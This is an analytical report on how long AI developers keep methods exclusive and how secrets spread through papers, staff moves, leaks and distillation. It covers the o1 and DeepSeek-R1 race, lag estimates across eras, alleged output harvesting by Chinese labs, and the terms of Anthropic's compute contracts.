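| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| 19 February 2025 | xAI Grok-3 mini | 160 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 194 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 258 |

OpenAI's exclusive period was therefore ten weeks if any rival reasoning model ends it, and more than six months if the rival model has to take first place on the ECI, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. R1 itself is a borderline case. DeepSeek reported that it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, but R1 was 12 points behind o1 on a broader set of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI had also announced o3, a better successor to o1, a month before R1 came out.

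#### What R1's paper disclosed

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with a paper that explained the main training procedure. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and software checks them. The procedure then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek described group relative policy optimisation in a paper of February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The method scores each answer against other answers to the same question. It needs less compute than common earlier methods, which used a second network, often as large as the first, to predict rewards. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation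 gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The R1 paper also showed that the method worked on a base model without any human-written examples of reasoning. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME during training. The paper reported that rewarding each step of the reasoning and searching through many possible steps had both failed, which could save rivals from repeating those attempts.

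DeepSeek had to discover all this without knowing OpenAI's method. Readers of its paper had much less to rediscover, but they did not have the training data or the full training code. Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried the published method on a smaller open model and scored 30 on AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47. *DAPO* (March 2025) describes several corrections that raised their score to 50. So a capable team with DeepSeek's paper needed about two months to fill in the missing details.

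#### What DeepSeek's efficiency methods saved

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or about 5.5%. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. The previous model, V2, gives a better idea of the savings because DeepSeek compared it with a conventional model of its own. V2 cost 42.5% less to train than that model, needed 93% less memory for the text it was processing, and could produce text almost six times as fast.

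The last figure matters most for reasoning models, which generate thousands of tokens per answer in both training and use. These methods let DeepSeek offer a low-cost product, but they did not stay secret because DeepSeek had published them too.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, August 2026) places the o1 episode in a longer pattern. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, a leading company finishes some promising research and jumps ahead with a new kind of model. Other developers then work out what it did and close the gap.

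They chose about four benchmarks typical of each era and ran most of the tests themselves, with open models set up as they would have been at release. On each benchmark, the era's best result counts as 100, and a model's overall score is the unweighted average of its benchmark scores. The lag is the time from the first leading closed model of the era to the first open model that matches it.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Lag | Average time between leaders' releases | Lag in releases |
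|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.7 |

The first lag is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to software developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to close the gap halves with each era, but the interval between the leaders' releases shrank even more. As the last column (the lag divided by the release interval) shows, followers now match a model when its makers are about three releases further on, up from just over two.

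The halving is also a weak trend. It depends on three eras whose starting points the researchers chose, and if the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the lag fell by only 30%. In Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, Kimi K2.6 had also passed Claude Opus 4.5, by 151.4 to 149.6, but GLM-5.2 was still a point below GPT-5.2. The researchers preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

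All of these lags start at release, so they leave out the time a company has a method to itself before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the delay for Claude Fable 5 was at most 114 days. The leader's head start on the method may therefore be four to seven months longer than the release dates suggest, depending on the model.

### Measuring a method as compute saved

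Researchers compare methods by how much training compute each needs to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, using the method behind the ECI to measure capability:

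capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year.

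The yearly saving is very uncertain. It was 4-fold, 5-fold or 20-fold depending on the Llama family, and the full range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold. Followers may save faster because they are aiming at a result someone has already reached. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a 60-fold yearly saving for them, but its author accepts that this is probably too high, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks.

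#### Do the savings depend on scale?

A single number for the compute a method saves is accurate only if the method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from small transformers one at a time and by training transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute, and the saving barely changed with size. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when the researchers required better performance.

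They then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and accounted for a total saving of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, while mixture-of-experts contributed about twofold. The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. If it holds, a rival with little compute gains less from learning a secret method whose benefit grows with compute. The rival may also fail to recognise the method's value, because it looks unimpressive in the small experiments the rival can run.

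#### Kaplan's statement on algorithms and compute

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. He credited rapid algorithmic progress but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

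Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic cannot confirm this because it cannot see its competitors' training data, but Epoch AI's rough estimates also suggest that methods can matter more than compute. By those estimates, xAI's Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, yet GPT-5 scored three points higher on the ECI.

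### Worked example: a threefold saving kept secret for six months

A company can measure how much compute its new methods save by comparing a new model with the performance curve of its old methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which the new model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to perform as well, a saving of slightly more than threefold.

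Suppose such a company trains its models on the equivalent of 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It can now do what would otherwise take 900,000, so while the secret lasts, it is worth 600,000 extra chips, about half of Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. Over six months, that is 300,000 chip-years, which would cost about $5.3 billion to rent at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

The lead in capability is less impressive. With Ho and colleagues' average value of k, a threefold saving raises capability by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.185 units on their scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.185 units is about 4.4 ECI points. The frontier moved that far in a little over three months at the pace of late 2025 and early 2026, and in just over two months at the faster pace of mid-2026.

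Several adjustments can change these figures:

- **Scope.** If the method speeds up a stage that uses only half the compute, the overall saving is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3), or 1.5-fold. The secret is then worth 150,000 chips, not 600,000.
- **Scale.** In Davidson's example, the same methods save only 2.5-fold at a third of the compute, so a smaller rival would gain less by learning the secret.
- **Rivals' own discoveries.** At sixfold a year, a rival's methods improve about 2.4-fold in six months anyway. The leader keeps its full advantage only if its other methods improve just as fast.
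- **Delays.** The company needs time to use the method, and so do its rivals. If it releases a model four months after the discovery, and rivals learn the secret after six months and need three more to respond, its model is alone on the market from month four to month nine.

For most secrets, the value measured in chips is therefore an upper limit. A buyer or investor should give more weight to the lead measured in months.

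### How methods reach rivals legitimately

Distillation and theft can speed up the spread of a method, but rivals can also learn about it legitimately. Published papers are the best-documented route, and they can prepare rivals before a product exists. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think. A 2023 OpenAI paper on rewarding each step of a solution had already suggested this direction. DeepSeek later found that technique unhelpful, so the paper revealed what OpenAI was working on but not how to make it work.

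Employees who change companies take with them details that papers leave out. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in the spring of 2023, and it released a competitive small model that September. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and included Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's best-known study of how performance grows with compute. These cases show that a few people can bring a new company close to the frontier within months or a few years, but not how much of that was due to specific secrets and how much to general skill. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, although taking confidential files remains illegal. Hiring can also reveal a company's plans. Cloutier and colleagues count OpenAI's recruitment of Noam Brown, known for game-playing AI that plans ahead, as an early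 sign of o1.

A released product shows rivals that something is possible, so they don't have to worry about spending money on a dead end. Its speed, price and answers give further clues. o1-preview showed that long reasoning was worth the cost, and DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. But DeepSeek must have started work before o1-preview came out, since it had already published its reinforcement learning method. Ten weeks is therefore an example of how fast a prepared rival can respond, and an unprepared one would need longer.

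#### Comparison with older industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed knowledge of the finished innovation within about a year. The information spread much as it does in AI, through channels including staff moves, professional meetings, suppliers, customers and reverse engineering.

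R1 arrived about four months after o1-preview, which makes AI look roughly three times as fast. The comparison is loose because Mansfield asked about information, while R1 shows that a rival had a working method of its own, which may differ from OpenAI's. The gap is also 14 months if counted from November 2023, when Reuters reported on Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning that Reuters later linked to o1.

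Learning about an innovation is also only part of copying it. In an earlier study of 48 product innovations, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators needed about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its costs. The share is probably lower for AI methods because engineers can test a software change without building a factory. The two months between R1 and *DAPO* suggest as much.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues more generally that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to keep a lasting lead. It cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This figure overstates the convergence, because gaps in test scores shrink as tests become too easy. But the lags above also support Abiri's view that a single method gives an advantage for months, not years.

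### When secrecy lasts

The record is too short for precise forecasts, but it supports rough starting estimates.

| Kind of idea | What rivals can observe | Likely exclusive period after first use |
|---|---|---|
| Published architecture or method | Most of the recipe | Until rivals' next training run, usually a few months |
| Unpublished method that changes what the product can do | The result and some of its costs | Two to five months to a first imitation, six to nine to equal performance |
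| Unpublished saving in pretraining | Little, except perhaps prices and the pace of releases | Perhaps six to 18 months |

The last estimate is the least certain, because outsiders don't know about the best-kept secrets. A possible example came to light in November 2026, when OpenAI published its pretraining losses. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than it did from 2022 to 2025. For nine months, the public had no direct measure of this change. The losses still don't show what OpenAI did, or how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more compute. OpenAI also measured them on its own code, so progress on other text may have been slower. Capability scores did not speed up as much, so whatever OpenAI did may have given it a smaller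 lead than the loss curve suggests.

Secrets last longer when they consist of many small adjustments, because no single paper or departing employee can convey them all. They also last longer when the benefit appears only in very large training runs, which few rivals can afford to repeat. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show that companies consider such details worth protecting. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know a secret, but rivals may also rediscover it faster. Secrecy is likely to fail early when rivals are already working on the same problem, as they were before o1, or when a senior team member leaves.

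A rival may also be slow to use a method that is no longer secret. Meta had far more computing power than DeepSeek, but the Llama 4 Maverick model it released more than two months after the R1 paper was not a reasoning model. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025 but, if nostalgebraist is right, took most of that year to get the full benefit of reasoning training. A forecast should therefore add the time each rival needs to turn a known method into a better model, which can be longer than the time the method stayed secret.

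## Judging what leaked data, code or model outputs give a rival

A rival usually needs months to learn a leader's methods from publications and new employees. A leak can reveal them overnight, but the rival still has to use the material to build a better model, and how long that takes depends on what leaked. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What gets out | What a rival can do with it | Soonest use | What the rival still lacks |
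|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and grading instructions | Train on the examples or write similar ones | Weeks | Chips, training software, the leader's next dataset |
| Source code | Copy product features or parts of a training system | Days for a feature, months for a training system | Data, weights, people who know the code |
| Weights | Run the model and train it further | Days, with enough chips | The means to make the next model |
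| Research plans | Drop dead ends and move staff to better ideas | Weeks to change course, months to a result | A working method |
| Outputs | Train its own model to imitate them | Weeks | Its own reinforcement learning, and any model the leader does not sell |

### Shared data suppliers

Frontier developers buy much of their post-training data from the same few companies. These suppliers hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write tasks, good answers and grading instructions, which a person or program uses to decide what to reward. The grading instructions can be more useful to a rival than the tasks and answers, because they describe the behaviour the developer wants, and the rival can use them to write its own examples.

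Mercor supplies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported on 2 April that the company had confirmed a breach through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Later that month, the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reported at least seven class actions over contractors' data, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers.

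Screenshots could show the tasks that contractors were working on. But The Next Web said only that training methods might have been exposed, and nobody has shown that a rival developer obtained the files. The pause may have hurt Meta more than the leak did, because a new set of training tasks takes weeks to months to build.

A breach at a shared supplier exposes several leading developers at once. If OpenAI and Anthropic each learned the other's priorities, their order would probably change little. A developer outside the leading group with plenty of chips but poor data would gain the most from the breach.

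Scale AI, another large supplier, exposed documents without being hacked. In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 Scale project files open to anyone with the link. They contained thousands of pages on work for Google, Meta and xAI, including manuals that Google had marked confidential. That month Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale. A supplier's customers may therefore leave because of who owns it, even if nothing has leaked to the new owner.

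### Code, plans and weights

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. Rivals could see how the product organises work around the model, and could copy features quickly. The release did not include the model's weights or training data.

Code for training systems is harder to use. In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputer software while preparing to run a start-up in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. His start-up never released a leading model. To use most of the files, it would have needed the chips or a manufacturer able to make them.

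Lawsuits between developers have established less. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and data-centre secrets. OpenAI denied this. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

Research plans leaked from OpenAI in early 2023, when a hacker read an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later and found that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Such delays make the effect of leaks hard to study, because outsiders may not know that a leak happened.

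Weights are the most complete thing a developer can lose. Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, and a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Within days, a programmer had adapted LLaMA to run on a laptop. On 13 March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. (Stanford could have obtained the weights legitimately, so Alpaca may not have depended on the leak.)

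The LLaMA leak gave outsiders a model whose largest version had taken about a million chip-hours to train. But LLaMA was already behind the frontier, and GPT-4 came out the day after Alpaca. A thief who took the leading model's weights would catch up almost at once, but would start to fall behind when the victim released its next model.

### What distillation transfers

In the original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If the teacher gives 70% to one word and 20% to another, the student learns both figures. Developers of commercial models generally don't release all these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text the model produces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls "synthetic data" the better name for this practice.

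Written reasoning carries far more information than final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small Llama model with 3 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning from commercial models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it scored between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, the best result with reasoning was only 16%, against 11% for answers alone. The GSM8K gain also overstates what the reasoning added. Meta's own post-trained version of the same model scores about 78%, so the ability was largely within reach of the base model, and the reasoning examples helped to bring it out.

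DeepSeek's R1 paper has a cleaner comparison between reinforcement learning and training on a stronger model's outputs, because it tries both on the same Qwen base model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 47% on AIME, while training on examples from R1 brought it to 72.6%, close to R1's own 79.8%. So a developer with outputs from a strong model can improve a small model more by training on them than by running reinforcement learning. Smaller models benefit less, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9% after training on R1's examples.

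Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that, across many abilities, distillation can probably cut the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. By the same arithmetic as for a secret training method, a threefold saving is worth about 4.4 ECI points, or two to three months of recent frontier progress. Savings on a single narrow skill can be far larger.

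#### What a copy leaves out

In *How distillation is used today*, posted under the name natolambert, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models and writes Interconnects, described the work a rival still has to do after copying a model's outputs. The rival uses the copied text, typically about a million prompts with good answers, early in post-training to give its own model the habit of reasoning. It then has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which take most of the compute, and another model's text cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra who also distils models, likewise attributes the real leaps in capability to reinforcement learning. Both writers know the work first-hand, but people who build open models also have reason to play down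 the charge of copying.

A model trained to imitate a rival's can also seem more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that people rated models trained on ChatGPT's answers almost as highly as ChatGPT. But the models had learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge, and they closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the copied data did not cover. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) similarly argues that matching the teacher model on one score does not show that a student model has kept the teacher's other abilities.

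Some small experiments have tested a variant in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), students mainly became more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Problems they had never solved accounted for at most an eighth of the gain. A better teacher does not always help. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two teachers that were stronger at programming lowered the student's score. After the student trained on 1,110 of one teacher's demonstrations, further training with that teacher added 0.84 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 2.54, so the true effect may be zero.

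*ForkLeft* (2026) found the opposite pattern with students of a different design. The gain for a student with 4 billion weights rose from 2.9 to 4.9 points as the teachers got stronger. But the teachers were all fairly small, and Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers. Access to the best model on the market may therefore help a rival less than the size of the lead suggests.

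A model distilled from a rival's can still surpass it later in some fields if its developer adds good training of its own. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

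### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), alleged much more.

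| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
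| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but better detection could explain part of the rise. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival benefits. Interconnects judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges in the February count contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in post-training. Anthropic's research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but the September report does not quantify that uplift.

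Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that anyone judging Kimi by such an answer was partly judging Claude. A ranking based on tests of a company's online service could therefore credit that company with the abilities of a rival's model. Testing published weights on independent computers removes this risk.

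Developers that train on the outputs of a rival's model can switch quickly to a newer one. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer can therefore start collecting examples almost as soon as a new leading model goes on sale, and it spends the following months on training.

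American security agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Its summary claims "significantly shorter" development times but gives no figure. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have used them, but the original R1, released in January 2025, could not.

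None of the three companies accused in Anthropic's February post had responded publicly when TechInformed covered it. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. 林 also reports that China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations baseless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, acknowledged that Anthropic improves its own models by distillation, but objected to unauthorised distillation. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

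### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in Frontend Code Arena, a web programming ranking, soon after its release in July 2026, and users then saw it call itself Claude (GenK, *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude*, 2026). On 22 July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The security agencies repeated the charge in September.

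A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other experts objected to the lack of evidence and noted that a model's output has no copyright. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had much effect.

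The window may have been longer than fifteen days, because Epoch AI already had a score for Fable 5 in June. Even so, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of training. It is more plausible that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from older Claude models. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names Opus, the class of Claude models below Fable, but not Fable. K3's habit of calling itself Claude suggests that its training data contained Claude's text, but some such text is on the public web, and the habit doesn't show how much the text helped. The evidence that Moonshot made some use of Claude in training is much stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 accounts for K3's abilities.

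### Has a leak ever changed the order?

No documented leak has clearly changed which developer is first on a general ranking. OpenAI stayed first on ECI for about a year after the 2023 intrusion. Google was the next company to take first place after Business Insider found Scale's exposed files, which included Google's own documents. OpenAI was still first more than two months after the Mercor breach. Anthropic had drawn level by November, although it was a Mercor customer and had accidentally published its own code.

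A change of leader soon after a leak would be weak evidence that the leak helped. If the leading company changed at random, at the rate seen in ECI up to June 2026, about 80% of six-month periods would contain at least one change.

Distillation is the better candidate because it is larger and continuous. Epoch AI found that every model to lead ECI from 2023 until its comparison in early 2026 was American, and the best open-weight models were still months behind in the first half of 2026. Both facts count against the idea that distillation puts followers in front, but followers with much less compute might have fallen further behind without it. Interconnected expects an end to distillation to set Chinese laboratories back temporarily and to hurt the independent ones most. If a leader stops selling its best model, how far those companies fall behind would be a useful test. K3's first place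 in web programming may be the closest example of a change in rank, but Moonshot's own reinforcement learning could explain it equally well.

### Worked example: a leak that saves four months of data work

Suppose a rival prepares data, compute and methods at the same time, and then needs three months to train and test a model:

time to release = longest of (data, compute, methods) + 3 months

A leaked dataset now saves it four months of data work. In each case below, methods take two months.

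| Data work without the leak | Wait for compute | Release without the leak | Release with the leak | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 10 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 5 months | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | None |

The rival saves the full four months only in the first case, where its data work would otherwise finish at least four months after the other inputs are ready. Engineers also need time to check and adapt the files. If that takes a month, the saving falls to three months in the first case but stays at two in the second. If only two months of data work remain when the leak arrives, it cannot save more than two months.

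At the 2026 pace, the frontier advances five to eight ECI points in four months. A rival that would have released a model ten points behind the leader would still be behind even if the leak saved it the full four months. One that would have been three points behind could take first place, but a company that close has probably bought similar data already, so the leak is unlikely to save it that much time. Chinese developers are further behind and have far fewer chips, so the third row is more likely to apply to them.

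## Reading a compute supply agreement

A rival with the right data and methods may still have to wait for chips, and its signed contracts are the best public guide to how long. Announcements usually emphasize a sum of money or a number of gigawatts, neither of which shows how much computing the buyer can do next year. Anthropic disclosed far more in the prospectus for its initial public offering, published on 26 October 2026, and in later amendments, including when its largest contracts begin, what it must pay and who can end them.

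### Eight terms to look for

Announcements give capacity in chips or in gigawatts, and either unit can mislead. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that a gigawatt can run about 690,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or enough of its newer GB200 chips to match 1.2 million H100s. The gigawatts may cover only the computing equipment or the whole site, and cooling and other overheads can add 10% to 70% to the equipment's power use. If the announcement says "up to", the figure is a maximum.

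The next terms are the date of first delivery and the ramp, the period over which the supplier delivers the rest of the capacity. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at a rate of at most $800 million a year in early 2026, so Meta probably had no more than about a third of the capacity by then.

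A contract's length and minimum payment determine how easily the buyer can change its plans. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Spread evenly, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes the minimums even if it uses less capacity. It can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel any Microsoft capacity that is never delivered.

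Either the supplier or the buyer may agree to exclusivity. A supplier may reserve a site for one customer, as Amazon seems to have done for Anthropic at Project Rainier, an Indiana campus with about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A buyer may agree to use only one supplier, as OpenAI did with Microsoft until January 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so a delay at one supplier harms it less than if it relied on that supplier alone.

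The last two terms are the supplier's right to take capacity back and whether the supplier is also a rival. SpaceX, which makes Grok, can end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out in January and March 2027. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own AI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans. A forecaster should count capacity as secure only until the earliest date the supplier can withdraw it.

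### Why the headline sum is a poor guide to next year

By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion (about 8%) falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and about half falls due after 2030.

Some of the total may never become capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the filing of 2 November, when the total was $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion came from contracts that a party could still end or that depended on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance, premises or permits. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this uncertain part within the year.

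The twelve-month figure also gives a rough check on growth. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $39.5 billion. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, the next twelve months would cost about $100 billion. The committed $70.7 billion is enough for about 2.4-fold growth. To grow faster, Anthropic would have to sign new contracts or keep paying SpaceX after the date when either side may end their agreement. The committed figure may not include those later payments.

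Totals from different dates are hard to compare. In September, Parekh cited a count by The Information of up to $517 billion in announced deals. Forlini put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the first version of the prospectus. These totals cover different sets of contracts, so the rise to $900.9 billion does not measure how much Anthropic bought that autumn.

### Google's sale of chips to Anthropic

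On 23 October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to as many as a million TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips), with well over a gigawatt coming online in 2026. A gigawatt of the TPUs Google already had provides about as much computing power as a million H100s. A million of its newest chip, Ironwood, would match about 2.3 million H100s. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the contract could roughly double or triple its computing power.

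In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced another agreement with Google and Broadcom, which helps design the chips, for "multiple gigawatts" of computing capacity starting in 2027. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, citing CNBC, puts the size at 3.5 gigawatts. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that Google also agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic in a deal that included five gigawatts over five years. The October contract could therefore help Anthropic's models in 2026, while the Broadcom agreement could not do so until 2027.

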